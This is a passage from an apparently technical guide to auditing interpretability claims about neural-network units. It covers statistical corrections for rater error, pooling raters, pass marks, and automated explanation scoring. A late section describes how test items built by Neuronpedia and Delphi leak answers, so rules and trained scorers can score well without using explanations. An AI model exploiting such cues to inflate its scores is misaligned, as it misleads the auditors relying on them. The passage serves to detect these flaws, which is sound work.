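Suppose 400 of 1,000 units are interpretable, and a rater has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.80. The rater passes 340 of the 400 interpretable units and 120 of the other 600. The reported share of interpretable units is therefore 46%, only 6 points too high, because the 60 wrongly failed units offset half of the 120 wrongly passed ones. But only 74% of the passed units are interpretable.

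If the two error rates are known, a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 recovers the true share. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it from the fact that

pass rate = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share).

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

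In the example, the estimate is (0.46 + 0.80 − 1)/(0.85 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.26/0.65, or 40%. The earlier correction for decoys uses the same formula with a sensitivity of 1.

The denominator, Youden's *J*, is 1 for a perfect rater and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Dividing by *J* also increases the uncertainty. With 300 rated units, the pass rate of 46% has a margin of error of about 5.6 points, but the corrected share has a margin of 8.7 points, even if the auditor knows both error rates exactly.

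Normally the auditor has to estimate them too. Let *p* be the pass rate among *n* rated units and *t* the corrected share. If the sensitivity *Se* comes from *m* units known to be interpretable and the specificity *Sp* from *r* units known not to be, the variance of the corrected share is approximately

(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *Se*(1 − *Se*)*t*²/*m* + *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)(1 − *t*)²/*r*) / *J*².

With 50 units of each known kind, the margin grows to about 15 points, so the interval runs from 25% to 55%. Rating thousands more ordinary units would reduce the margin only to about 12 points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 known units.

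Edwards and colleagues' example has the same problem. In a survey of pregnant participants in East Africa, 12 of 225 rapid tests for HIV were positive, or 5.3%. The correction reduced this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The error was this large mostly because the specificity estimate came from only 32 people without HIV. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a specificity estimate based on three labels pushed three of four corrected shares below zero.

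The variance formula is good enough for planning a study but less suited to reporting a result. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* warns that intervals based on Rogan and Gladen's normal approximation perform poorly, and the other standard intervals it considers treat the error rates as known. An auditor can instead use a bootstrap that repeatedly resamples both the rated units and the known ones, an option Edwards and colleagues list.

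### Finding the error rates without an answer key

In medicine, researchers can often estimate a quick test's sensitivity and specificity by comparing it with a much more accurate test. Neural network units have no agreed true meaning, so an auditor has no ready list of interpretable and uninterpretable units to compare human ratings with.

A thorough investigation of some units could stand in for the better test, but investigators make mistakes too. In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) simulated a reference test that missed about a third of true cases. Treating it as perfect made the specificity of the other tests look at least 10% too low. Similarly, if investigators often missed real meanings, raters would look too lenient.

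Raters' answers can be checked with certainty on decoys or on networks built with known component roles, but these may be unlike the units under audit. For example, a decoy page of snippets from many different units is probably easier to reject than the page of a real polysemantic neuron. Error rates can change even between similar tasks. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured how well language models judged other models' answers. On biology questions, one judge had a *J* of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. In his simulations, correcting one model's results with the judge's error rates on another model could make a comparison worse than leaving it uncorrected.

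If an auditor can't measure the error rates at all, they can calculate the share for every plausible pair. These are the results for a pass rate of 46%:

| Specificity | Sensitivity 0.75 | Sensitivity 0.85 | Sensitivity 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 36% | 29% | 25% |
| 0.80 | 47% | 40% | 35% |
| 0.90 | 55% | 48% | 42% |

If each error rate is uncertain by 10 points, the true share could be anywhere from 25% to 55%, before counting sampling error. If raters passed 46% of uninterpretable units, the true share could be zero.

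There is a less fragile method for an auditor who can afford some thorough investigations. It gives all the sampled units a quick rating, investigates a random subset of units from the same population, and uses the quick ratings only to adjust the result:

share = thorough share in subset + *λ* × (quick pass rate in the rest − quick pass rate in subset).

The analyst chooses *λ* to minimize the variance. Fiedler calls this estimator PPI++ and found that its intervals stayed reliable in simulations where the Rogan-Gladen correction failed, partly because PPI++ does not divide by *J*. In the running example, investigating 100 units would give a margin of 9.6 points on its own. Adding quick ratings of 1,000 other units would reduce the margin to 7.6 points, as would about 60 more investigations. The validity of the estimate still depends on the validity of the investigations.

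### Pooling several raters

Asking three people to rate every unit can reduce the number of mistakes, depending on how the analyst combines their verdicts. If each has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.80, and their mistakes are independent, the results are:

| Rule for passing a unit | Units passed | Passed units that are interpretable | Interpretable units missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater says yes | 46% | 74% | 15% |
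| At least two of three say yes | 44% | 86% | 6% |
| All three say yes | 25% | 98% | 39% |

Majority voting improves the list at almost no cost in certified share. Requiring unanimity makes the list nearly free of mistakes, but the 25% is a poor estimate of the true 40%, because it leaves out 39% of the interpretable units. Unanimity suits a claim about particular units, where a wrong pass does more harm than a wrong fail. (Bayes' rule, which the procedure for labelling images used, can also take account of how common interpretable units are.)

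An auditor estimating a share usually does better to rate more units than to rate each unit more often. Suppose the auditor can pay for 300 verdicts and knows the raters' error rates. After correcting for those errors, one rater for each of 300 units gives a margin of error of 8.7 points, while a majority vote of three raters for each of 100 units gives about 11.6 points. The auditor still needs several raters on some units to measure how well the raters agree.

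### When raters make the same mistake

The figures for three raters assume that one rater's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. But raters usually look at the same page of examples, so they may all make the same mistake if that page is misleading. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* makes the same point about medical tests that work in similar ways, for example by measuring the same substance in the blood.

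Suppose 10% of the uninterpretable units have pages so misleading that every rater passes them, and each rater independently passes one in nine of the rest. Each rater's specificity is still 0.80, so the results for a single rater don't change. But only 83% of the units that a majority passes are interpretable, and with unanimity the share falls from 98% to 80%. Unanimity now does worse than a majority vote because it rejects many interpretable units but still passes every unit with a misleading page.

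Latent class models, which Keddie and colleagues studied, are meant to estimate error rates without a reference test. The simplest version assumes that raters make mistakes independently. It finds the share of interpretable units, the sensitivity and the specificity that best explain how often zero, one, two or three raters pass a unit. With a very large sample from this example, it would estimate that 45% of units are interpretable and that raters have a specificity of 89%. Both figures are too high because the model counts most of the units with misleading pages as interpretable. The model would still fit the verdicts perfectly, because it has three unknowns to explain three independent frequencies, so a good fit is not evidence that the raters' mistakes were independent.

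Keddie and colleagues recommend allowing for correlated mistakes even when researchers aren't sure there are any. Their simulated data included a test that worked differently from the other four, so its mistakes were independent of theirs. A rating study could do something similar by giving some raters different inputs, such as examples from the whole range of activation or from another dataset. If units that pass unanimously on their top activations often fail on the new inputs, the original raters probably shared a mistake.

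### Pass marks for a single unit

The forced-choice task has right answers, so an auditor can set a pass mark from the binomial distribution. If 30 people each answer once and are only guessing, the probability of 20 or more correct answers is 4.9%. A unit therefore needs 20 correct answers to beat chance at the one-sided 5% level. It needs 28 to show, at the same level, that the true rate of correct answers is above 80%, because a unit with a rate of exactly 80% would get 28 or more only 4.4% of the time.

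Many good units would miss the higher mark. A unit with a true rate of 90% would reach 28 correct answers only 41% of the time, and one with a true rate of 95% would reach it 81% of the time. A developer who wants to certify individual units at 80% needs to either collect more answers per unit or accept a much smaller certified share.

The lower mark is too easy to reach if raters can score above 50% by elimination. With a baseline of 60%, like the one Colin and colleagues measured for ResNet-50, the mark rises from 20 to 23.

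A 5% risk per unit also adds up over many units. If raters were guessing on 950 of 1,000 units, about 47 of those would reach 20 correct answers. If the other 50 units had a true rate of 80%, about 49 of them would pass, so almost half of all the passes would be due to luck. When few units are interpretable, the auditor needs a higher pass mark or a second test of the units that passed.

These calculations treat the 30 answers as independent, but in the study by Zimmermann and colleagues, three people answered each version of a trial, so 30 answers came from ten pairs of query images. If one pair is unusually easy or misleading, it affects three answers. With a correlation of 0.25 between answers to the same pair, 30 answers would carry about as much information as 20 independent ones. Using 30 different pairs would avoid the problem.

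### What a sample without Y can rule out

A developer may report that none of 60 randomly sampled units represents Y. If a fraction *p* of all units represented Y, the probability of drawing none of them would be (1 − *p*)⁶⁰, which falls below 5% only when *p* is above about 4.9%. The result is therefore still consistent with about 5% of units representing Y, or roughly 50,000 features in a dictionary of one million (a dictionary is the full list of an autoencoder's features).

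For larger samples, the limit is approximately 3/*n*. Rating 3,000 features without finding Y would still allow about 1,000 in the same dictionary.

Those limits assume that raters always recognise Y. If they recognise it with probability *s*, the limit becomes about 3/(*sn*). With 60 units and *s* = 0.2, it rises from 5% to about 24%. The Rogan-Gladen correction doesn't help, because a pass rate of zero always gives a corrected share of zero or less. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge with a sensitivity of about 0.2 that flagged no defects in a batch of conversations, although human reviewers confirmed 23. An auditor can estimate *s* by mixing in units already known to represent Y, or something equally hard to recognise, and measuring the share that raters find.

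Even perfect ratings of every feature would not show that the model lacks a concept, because the dictionary may have no feature for it. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Rare concepts were less likely to have a feature. As a rough guide, Templeton and colleagues suggest that finding a feature for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens takes a dictionary with around a billion live features. The model can also represent a concept through a combination of features. For example, it can represent New York City with one feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York state.

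### How much of the model's behaviour the certified units explain

A certified share counts each unit once, however much it affects what the model does. To measure behaviour, an auditor can keep the certified units of one layer active, set everything else in that layer to its average value, and see how well the model still predicts text. If *L* is the model's loss (its prediction error), *L*₀ its loss with the whole layer set to its average, and *L*꜀ its loss with only the certified units active, the fraction recovered is

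(*L*₀ − *L*꜀) / (*L*₀ − *L*).

If the loss is 3.2 for the full model, 3.6 with the whole layer averaged and 3.5 with only the certified units kept, the certified units recover 25% of the loss increase caused by averaging the layer. Because units interact, the uncertified units may not account for exactly the other 75%. The auditor should also remove only the certified units and measure the rise in loss.

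A layer's units do not capture all of its activity. Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders that explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, which could leave up to 35% outside every feature. At 65%, certified features that carried 60% of the explained variance would account for about 39% of the total. Variance is also an imperfect guide to behaviour because a small change in activations can have a large effect on the output. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes methods for tracing a model's computation that keep the unexplained part as a separate term. An audit can likewise report certified units, uncertified units and reconstruction error separately.

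Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tested how much of a model's behaviour survives when written explanations replace its units. They replaced one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, with a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts a layer's output from its input. A language model wrote a one-sentence explanation of each of the transcoder's 32,768 units. Another language model used the explanations to predict each unit's activation, and the researchers substituted these predictions for the real activations. When they did this for every unit, the loss rose about as much as if they had set the transcoder's output to zero.

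Paulo and Belrose blame this mainly on explanations that are too broad. Only 32 of the units are active at a time. If each explanation wrongly predicts activity on 1% of the inputs where its unit is inactive, about 330 units will appear active at once, ten times the real number. The measured error rate was about 20%. Adjusting the predictions to match how often each unit is active removed many false predictions of activity, but also many correct ones.

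Human labels might do better, since these explanations were short and machine-written, and the model that read them was fairly small. But the same arithmetic applies to human labels. A label that is wrong on 1% of the inputs where its unit is silent would look excellent in most rating studies, yet thousands of such labels together could describe the layer's behavior very poorly.

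## Replacing raters with automated scores

Auditors can collect human ratings for a few thousand units, but a large sparse autoencoder has millions. Researchers have therefore used language models both to interpret units and to score the interpretations. An explainer model writes an interpretation of a unit based on inputs that activate it. A scorer model then uses the interpretation to predict when the unit will be active on new inputs. The unit's automated score measures how well those predictions match its real activations.

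A feature from Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, can illustrate several of these scores. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training sparse autoencoders, prints the material given to the explainer and scorer for this feature. The feature's top activations were on words such as "round" and "circular". The resulting explanation was that the feature fires on words describing round or circular shapes, including "rounded" and "cylindrical".

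### Simulation

Bills and colleagues introduced simulation scoring in 2023, when they used GPT-4 to interpret neurons in GPT-2. The scorer uses the interpretation to predict how strongly the unit will activate at each token in a passage. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

One snippet for the Gemma feature begins "The tube may be cylindrical (or conical) with circular". The feature's activation was 55.0 on "circular" and 16.75 on "cylindrical". On a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is the feature's strongest activation, these become 10 and 3, and the other seven words get 0. The interpretation identifies the right words but not how strongly each one activates the feature, so a scorer might predict 10 for "circular" and 9 for "cylindrical". The correlation between predicted and actual values over the nine words would then be 0.88.

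Chiaburu and colleagues adapted simulation to images. They divided each image into 16 squares and had one model describe every square. The explainer then received the descriptions and activations for five strongly activating images. The scorer predicted the activation of each square in five other strongly activating images and five random ones, for a total of 160 predictions per unit.

A unit that the explainer described as responding to green vegetation scored 0.76, but the scorer predicted 8 or 9 for four of the first six squares, where the real value was 5. Correlation does not penalise predictions that are too high overall, so a label can get a good simulation score without being able to predict actual activation levels.

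Simulation is expensive because the scorer has to produce a number for every token. To save money, researchers usually test each unit on a mix of top-activating and random passages.

### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, proposed tests that take less compute and need only yes-or-no answers. They argue that an interpretation should mainly distinguish inputs that activate a feature from inputs that do not. Fewer than 0.01% of contexts activate a typical feature, so knowing whether it is active matters more than knowing how strongly.

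In detection, the scorer reads the interpretation and several excerpts, and picks those in which the unit should be active. Jin and colleagues used 15 new excerpts for each feature. For the Gemma feature, five of them describe something round or circular, such as a crater or a watch-like silver bezel. A sixth mentions "the eleventh round" of a racing series, and the other nine contain nothing round. Since the interpretation is about shapes, a careful scorer would pick the first five. If the feature fires on the word "round" in any sense, that scorer would classify 14 of the 15 excerpts correctly (93%). A scorer that picked none would still classify nine correctly (60%).

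Detection scores from different studies may not be comparable. Jin and colleagues report accuracy, while *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) reports F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In the *RouterInterp* test, 15% of the excerpts were positive, so a scorer that always answered yes would get an F1 of 0.26. With an even split, the same scorer would get 0.67.

Fuzzing tests individual tokens. The scorer sees excerpts with some words marked and decides whether the marks show where the unit is active. In the phrase "a circular polished silver bezel", a mark would be right on "circular" but wrong on "silver". Detection can't distinguish these cases because the excerpt is the same in both. Paulo and colleagues found that fuzzing correlated with simulation more closely than their other scores did.

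Running both tests can expose a label that gives the right word but leaves out the context. Suppose a feature fires on "round" only when it describes a shape, and its label is "the word 'round'". The label would score well in fuzzing, since the marks on "round" would usually be right. But in detection, the scorer would wrongly pick a snippet about the eleventh round of a racing series.

### Three other ways to test an interpretation

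Paulo and colleagues also developed two scores that do not require the scorer to answer a question. Surprisal scoring measures how much better a language model predicts an excerpt after reading the interpretation than after reading a fixed substitute. An interpretation about round shapes should help the model predict the snippet about the bezel but not one about Facebook. Embedding scoring uses a small model to turn the interpretation and the excerpts into vectors, then checks whether activating excerpts are closer to the interpretation than non-activating ones. Both scores are the AUC for ranking activating excerpts above non-activating ones. Embedding scoring was the fastest method, and surprisal scoring agreed least with the others.

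All of these scores concern the inputs that activate a unit. Intervention scoring instead tests the unit's effect on the model's output. Researchers change the unit's activation, let the model write text, and measure how much that text helps the scorer predict the interpretation. If *z* is the interpretation, *i* is text written with the change, and *g* is text written without it, the score is the average of log *p*(*z* | *i*) − log *p*(*z* | *g*).

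Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes a model produce words associated with reputation. It had no simple interpretation in terms of inputs, and its detection score was only 0.6. A rater who read its top activations might have called it uninterpretable. Intervention scoring provides some causal evidence, which ratings cannot provide.

### Scores without words

Some scores require no interpretation of the unit. Klindt and colleagues proposed an interpretability index for image networks, the average similarity between pairs of a unit's top five images. Their main measure of similarity compares how another image network processes the two images. For a unit that responds to round shapes, the top images might show a plate, a clock and three wheels. The index would be high if the similarity measure captured their common shape, but could be low if the measure gave more weight to their different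 colours and backgrounds.

They also automated the forced-choice task. Their program compares each of the two query images with nine strongly activating references and picks the query that most closely matches any single reference. Its accuracy was often near the maximum, so they preferred the index for comparing units. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel's machine interpretability score (2024) also automates the task, and Paulo and Belrose have proposed a way to evaluate autoencoder features without explanations.

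Another wordless measure, the Monosemanticity Score, uses every image in a dataset instead of the top few. It averages the similarity of all pairs of images, giving more weight to pairs in which both images strongly activate the unit. Chiaburu and colleagues calculated this score and the simulation score for 27 combinations of autoencoder, image network and dataset. They found no apparent correlation between the two scores, so a developer can't substitute one for the other.

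A language model can also give quick verdicts like those described earlier for human raters. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rate the consistency of 100 random features from each of several autoencoders on a scale from 1 to 5. Their own design averaged 4.44 at one setting, and the next best averaged 4.25. Such ratings are easy to collect, but they can't be checked against the unit's activations as predictions can.

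### Matching units to annotated concepts

A study needs neither an explainer nor a scorer if people have already marked which inputs contain which concepts. A program then compares each unit's activations with each concept's annotations and reports the best match. Chiaburu and colleagues cite work by Klotz and colleagues (2026) that evaluates autoencoders this way, using annotated concepts from CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, and COCO, a set of everyday scenes.

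People make the annotations once, and the program can then use them to score any number of units. Anyone can check the annotations. But the program can find only concepts on the list. If the annotators marked wheels and plates but not round shapes, the best match for our round-shape unit might be "wheel". A poor match can mean either that the unit has no clear meaning or that its meaning is missing from the list. This matters most when auditors are looking for unusual concepts, because those are the least likely to have annotations.

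### Cost and coverage

Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing interpretations for a million features with their setup would cost $200, or about a fiftieth of a cent each. In the human studies, 30 answers in the forced-choice task cost about $4.80 per unit, and checking one label with Oikarinen and colleagues' method cost $2.16. The comparison isn't exact, because the $200 does not include scoring and the human studies did not pay anyone to write labels. But even if scoring cost a hundred times as much as writing the interpretations, it would still be far cheaper than human raters.

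Automation also saves time. Chiaburu and colleagues' participants needed an average of 25 minutes to interpret and simulate two units. Jin and colleagues' interpretability evaluation took about ten minutes per autoencoder and covered 128 features in each.

At these prices an auditor can score every unit instead of a sample, which removes sampling error from the certified share. The scorer's mistakes still need the corrections described in the previous section, with the scorer's sensitivity and specificity in place of the rater's.

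Even a full run misses some units. Paulo and colleagues collected activations over 10 million tokens for autoencoders with about 131,000 features per layer. On average, 15% of the features never activated and 30% activated no more than 200 times. With a dataset closer to the autoencoders' training data, the shares fell to 1% and 15%. Their explainer was also given excerpts of only 32 tokens, so they expected it to miss features that depend on longer stretches of text. An auditor should ask for the number of features scored as well as the average score.

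### Three ways to compare scores with people

Developers often defend an automated score by reporting that it agrees with human judgement. That can mean three different things:

1. The model gives the same answers as a person.
2. The score ranks units in the same order as people do.
3. The model writes labels as good as a person's.

We need separate evidence that an automated scorer answers questions as people would, ranks units as they would, and explains units well. A scorer could match people on nearly every question but rank similar units differently, and one that scores well may still explain units poorly.

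These are the main results that compare automated methods with people:

| Study | Task | Human sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasy and colleagues | Decide whether highlighted words fit an interpretation | 150 excerpts, two people each | 86% human–model agreement, kappa 0.60; 81% human–human agreement, kappa 0.49 |
| Jin and colleagues | Write an interpretation, then do detection | 30 features, three people | 97.3% of answers match; correlation of 0.74 between scores |
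| Chiaburu and colleagues | Write an interpretation, then do simulation | Two units, 16 people | Correlation of 0.62 across 14 images |
| Klindt and colleagues | Forced choice between images | Answers from Zimmermann and colleagues' 2023 study | AUC of up to 0.71 |

Only Lasy and colleagues report agreement beyond chance. They studied gpt-oss-20b, a language model that sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, known as experts. Their units are the model's choices about which experts to use, so their results may not transfer to neurons or features. They took six excerpts for each of 25 experts in one layer. Two people and the scorer independently judged whether the highlighted words fitted the interpretation.

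Agreement (kappa) was higher between people and the scorer than between the two people, but the difference was not statistically significant. The standard deviations of the two kappas under resampling were 0.15 and 0.165, both larger than the difference between the kappas. The study suggests that the scorer agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, but it is too small to rule out a real difference in either direction.

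Agreement about whether words fit an interpretation is also not evidence that the interpretation is true. At the layer where people and the scorer agreed on 86% of excerpts, the interpretations predicted the model's choices with an F1 of only about 0.46. The scorer seems to have applied the interpretations much as people did, but the interpretations were often wrong or incomplete.

Klindt and colleagues' result is weaker evidence that a program can replace raters. Their program reached an AUC of 0.71, where 0.5 is chance, and only in the early layers of ResNet-50. They call it a good first proxy for human perception and restrict most of their later analysis to an early layer. Similarity between images probably works better for the colours and textures that early layers detect than for the more abstract patterns in later ones.

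Chiaburu and colleagues' correlation of 0.62 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. It was calculated across images, so it suggests that the same images were easy or difficult for the model and the participants. It doesn't show whether the two would rank units in the same order. Both scored higher on the unit for water than on the unit for branches, but two units would be ranked in the same order half the time by chance.

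Zeng and colleagues also had people verify GPT-4o's ratings. The averages were above 4 out of 5, so ratings could often fall within a point of each other by chance, as in the study of nine evaluators discussed earlier. An auditor should therefore look for chance-corrected agreement on the same features before relying on such ratings.

### How 97.3% and 0.74 can both be right

Jin and colleagues found that a person and GPT-5-mini, their scorer, agreed on 97.3% of individual yes-or-no answers. The person's and the model's scores for the 30 features, which were calculated from those answers, had a correlation of 0.74.

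Each person gave 450 answers, 15 for each feature. If 2.7% of those answers differed from the model's, the person and the model disagreed about 12 times, so most features probably had no disagreements. But a feature's score is the share of its 15 answers that were right. When the person and the model disagree, exactly one of them is right, so each disagreement moves their scores for that feature apart by 1/15, or 6.7 percentage points.

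That is a big difference if the features all have similar scores, and here they probably did. Mean scores were about 92% for four of the five autoencoder designs in the study, which means that a typical feature lost only one or two answers out of 15. When people's and the model's scores have the same average and spread, their correlation is

*r* = 1 − *v*/(2*s*²),

where *v* is the average squared difference between the two scores for a feature, and *s* is the standard deviation of the scores across features. Twelve disagreements scattered at random over 30 features give *v* = (12/30) × (1/15)², or about 0.0018. If *s* is 6 percentage points, *r* is about 0.75, close to the reported figure. If *s* were 15 points, the same 12 disagreements would give a correlation of 0.96.

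The two measures were loosely connected across the three annotators. One annotator matched 97.8% of the model's answers and had a correlation of 0.74, while another matched 97.6% and had a correlation of 0.86.

Jin and colleagues do not report kappa, but it was probably high. If people and the model each answered yes a third of the time, kappa would be about 0.94, and if they answered yes a tenth of the time, it would still be about 0.85. This is reasonable evidence that the model's answers match people's on this task. The evidence that its ranking of features matches theirs is weaker, partly because a correlation of 0.74 from 30 features has a 95% interval of roughly 0.52 to 0.87.

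Even that correlation may overstate how reliable the ranking is. The people and the model saw the same 15 snippets for each feature, so a feature that happened to get easy snippets would score well with both. If a feature's true accuracy is 92%, its score on 15 randomly chosen snippets has a standard error of about 7 points, as large as the whole spread assumed above. People and the model could therefore agree on a ranking that would change with new snippets. An auditor who wants to rank features should ask for many more snippets per feature and check that the order holds on a second set.

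### Who writes better labels

Chiaburu and colleagues found that their automated method predicted the units' activations better than the average participant did. For the unit that responds to branches, the model's predictions correlated at 0.66 with the real activations, against a mean of 0.51 for people. For the unit that responds to water, the figures were 0.88 and 0.63. People's scores varied widely (the standard deviations were 0.15 and 0.31), even after the researchers excluded participants whose explanations were missing or very vague.

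The model's advantage may have come mostly from its predictions, so these results do not show that it wrote better explanations. The participants and the model each wrote an explanation and then predicted activations from it. Most participants identified branches and water, much as the model did, and the researchers concluded that predicting activations was the harder part. Jin and colleagues' annotators also did both tasks, so the 97.3% doesn't separate the quality of the explanations from the accuracy of the predictions either.

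A study could distinguish better labels from a better scorer by collecting labels from people and from the explainer, then giving both sets to the same new raters and the same scorer. The explainer's labels are better if both the raters and the scorer predict more accurately with them, and the scorer is the better predictor if it outperforms the raters on both sets. Bau and colleagues ran part of this comparison in 2017, when raters confirmed more of the phrases written by people than of the program's labels. Today's explainers may be much better than that early program, but only a direct comparison can establish that.

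### When the people are unreliable

Agreement with people is a limited test of a scorer if people often disagree. In Lasy and colleagues' study, two people agreed on 81% of excerpts. Suppose every excerpt has a right answer, and both people make mistakes independently and equally often. Each would then be right about 89% of the time, since 0.89² + 0.11² is about 0.81. Even a perfect scorer would agree with each person on only 89% of excerpts. The actual scorer agreed on 86%. On these assumptions, it was right about 96% of the time, more often than the people.

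But the scorer and the people may make the same mistakes. Suppose that 10% of the excerpts mislead everyone, perhaps because the interpretation is ambiguous, and that people also make individual slips at the same rate as before. Two people would still agree on 81% of excerpts. The table compares two possible scorers, neither of which makes individual slips:

| Scorer | Answers that are right | Agreement with each person |
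|---|---|---|
| Misled by the same excerpts as people | 90% | 89% |
| Never misled | 100% | 81% |

A developer who chose a scorer for its agreement with people would choose one that copies their mistakes over a more accurate one, because the more accurate scorer would agree with people less often.

Unreliable ratings also limit how strongly an automated score can correlate with them. If the errors in two measures are independent, their correlation can be at most the square root of the product of their reliabilities. With the reliabilities from the study of nine evaluators (0.07 for one evaluator and 0.38 for the mean), a perfect automated score could correlate at most about 0.26 with one evaluator's ratings and 0.62 with the mean. A correlation as low as these limits would not be evidence against the automated score, and a higher one would suggest shared errors or luck.

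For simulation, detection and fuzzing, the unit's measured activations determine which predictions are right, so they are a better standard than human opinion. An auditor can have people and the scoring model make predictions on the same inputs, then compare their accuracy. People are still needed if the audit relies on humans understanding the labels, since a model might predict well from a label that means little to a human reader.

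## Checking what an automated score measures

A high automated score can come from how a program built the test items, a lucky choice of text, or patterns that exist in a network before training. Auditors can check for each of these before accepting the score, and can also test whether high-scoring units are useful for anything.

### A rule that ignores the interpretation

Neuronpedia is a public website that stores features with their interpretations and scores. In the single-author preprint *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined Neuronpedia's fuzzing runs for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. In these runs, scorers judge whether marked words fit an interpretation. Chen compared the scorers with a rule that uses neither the interpretation nor the text. The rule answers yes if the excerpt's middle token is marked and no otherwise.

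A typical run has 20 excerpts that activate the feature and five that do not, so a scorer that always said yes would be right 80% of the time. Chen therefore used balanced accuracy, which gives the two kinds of excerpt equal weight:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of activating excerpts answered yes + share of other excerpts answered no).

A scorer that always says yes gets 0.5. Over 1,001 runs, the rule averaged 0.979 and the language models 0.838. (Nearly all the runs used Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B and date from early 2025, so newer scorers might do better.)

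The rule works because of how the program builds the excerpts. It cuts 17 tokens around the feature's strongest activation, which puts the peak on the middle token in 91.3% of activating excerpts. It then marks every token that is at least 30% as active as the peak, and these nearly always include the middle one. The other excerpts have no active tokens to mark, so the program picks positions at random. But it restarts its random number generator from the same point each time, so it marks the same positions in every such excerpt and almost never marks the middle one. It also marks more tokens in these excerpts, an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9 in activating excerpts. A rule based only on the number of marks scored 0.969.

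Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the program's code and had to infer which version produced the runs. A wrong guess would change only the positions of the marks in the non-activating excerpts. If those positions were completely random, the middle-token rule would score 0.880 and would no longer be significantly better than the language models (p = 0.16). The result for the number of marks does not depend on their positions.

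Other programs give away the answer in other ways:

| Test items | What the rule looks at | Rule | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | Mark on the middle token | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | Number of marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma-2-2B | Mark on the middle token | 0.552 | 0.794 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma-2-2B | Number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
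| Delphi, GPT-2 small | No mark at one fixed position | 0.978 | Not available |

The Gemma figures come from only 27 runs on 12 features. Delphi is the current version of the software Paulo and colleagues released for detection and fuzzing. Chen also found that 10 of the 50 test excerpts Delphi drew for each feature had already been given to the explainer. An auditor should ask for test excerpts that were not given to the explainer.

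### Do scorers take the shortcut?

A scorer could ignore these cues and still get a good score by reading the interpretation. To check whether three language models did this, Chen looked for excerpts in which the middle-token rule gives the wrong answer, and found only 16 for each model. The models accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 activating excerpts that had no mark in the middle, and rejected all five non-activating excerpts that had one, so they rarely followed this cue. It is less clear whether they used the number of marks. They did better on features for which counting marks also worked better (correlations of about 0.3), but this could have other causes.

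Chen also tested whether the position of the peak changes which features score highest, using simulation scores for 49 features. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among preset answers instead of writing text. Chen declares no affiliation with or funding from Jev's maker, TypeSafe AI.

Chen preregistered the criterion for harm, which was that Jev's scores on Neuronpedia's excerpts would correlate more closely with a rule based on the middle token than with Jev's scores on ordinary text. The criterion was not met, as the rank correlation was 0.51 with the rule and 0.73 with the scores on ordinary text. This is reassuring, but the test could have missed a smaller effect. When Chen tried it on simulated rankings, it did not detect harm until the cue had a weight of 60%.

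Jev averaged 0.478 on Neuronpedia's excerpts and 0.331 on ordinary text, and scored lower on ordinary text for 44 of the 49 features. The passages of ordinary text were also longer and more often random, so the cue may not explain the whole difference. If an audit certifies every feature above a pass mark, lower scores could change which features pass even if the ranking stays the same.

The risk is greater if a developer has trained the scorer on items like these. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's excerpts to predict which tokens activate a feature. It scored 0.526 on new features, compared with 0.438 when trained without interpretations. On ordinary text, the version trained with interpretations scored 0.193.

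### Shuffled explanations

A shuffled-explanation control gives the scorer another unit's interpretation. The score should fall to about chance if the scorer relies on the interpretation, but stay high if it relies on a cue in the items.

For the test on ordinary text, Chen cut 64-token passages at random points, so the peak could fall anywhere. Jev scored 0.331 with the real interpretations and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 0.194 with the real ones and 0.019 with the shuffled ones. A rule that always predicted activity at the same position scored at most 0.015. These results are good evidence that the interpretations carry information about the features and that scorers can use it.

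An auditor needs both the shuffled control and the best explanation-free rule, meaning the most accurate rule that ignores the interpretation. In another of Chen's tests, which joined several of Neuronpedia's excerpts into longer passages, Jev scored 0.476 with real interpretations and 0.021 with shuffled ones, so it was clearly using them. But a rule that predicted activity in the middle of each excerpt scored 0.496 without any interpretation, so the items were too easy for Jev's 0.476 to mean much.

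A simulation can also raise its score by identifying which passages are active, without identifying which tokens are. OpenAI's 2023 data on GPT-2 neurons mix strongly activating passages with random ones, and list the five strongest first. A rule that predicted activity on every token of those five passages scored 0.227 over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4. GPT-4 had no access to the order of the passages, so it can't have used this rule.

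The two kinds of skill can be separated. If *r* is the simulation score, then

*r* = *r*ᵥᵥ √(1 − *η*²) √(1 − *η̂*²) + *r*ᵦ *η* *η̂*,

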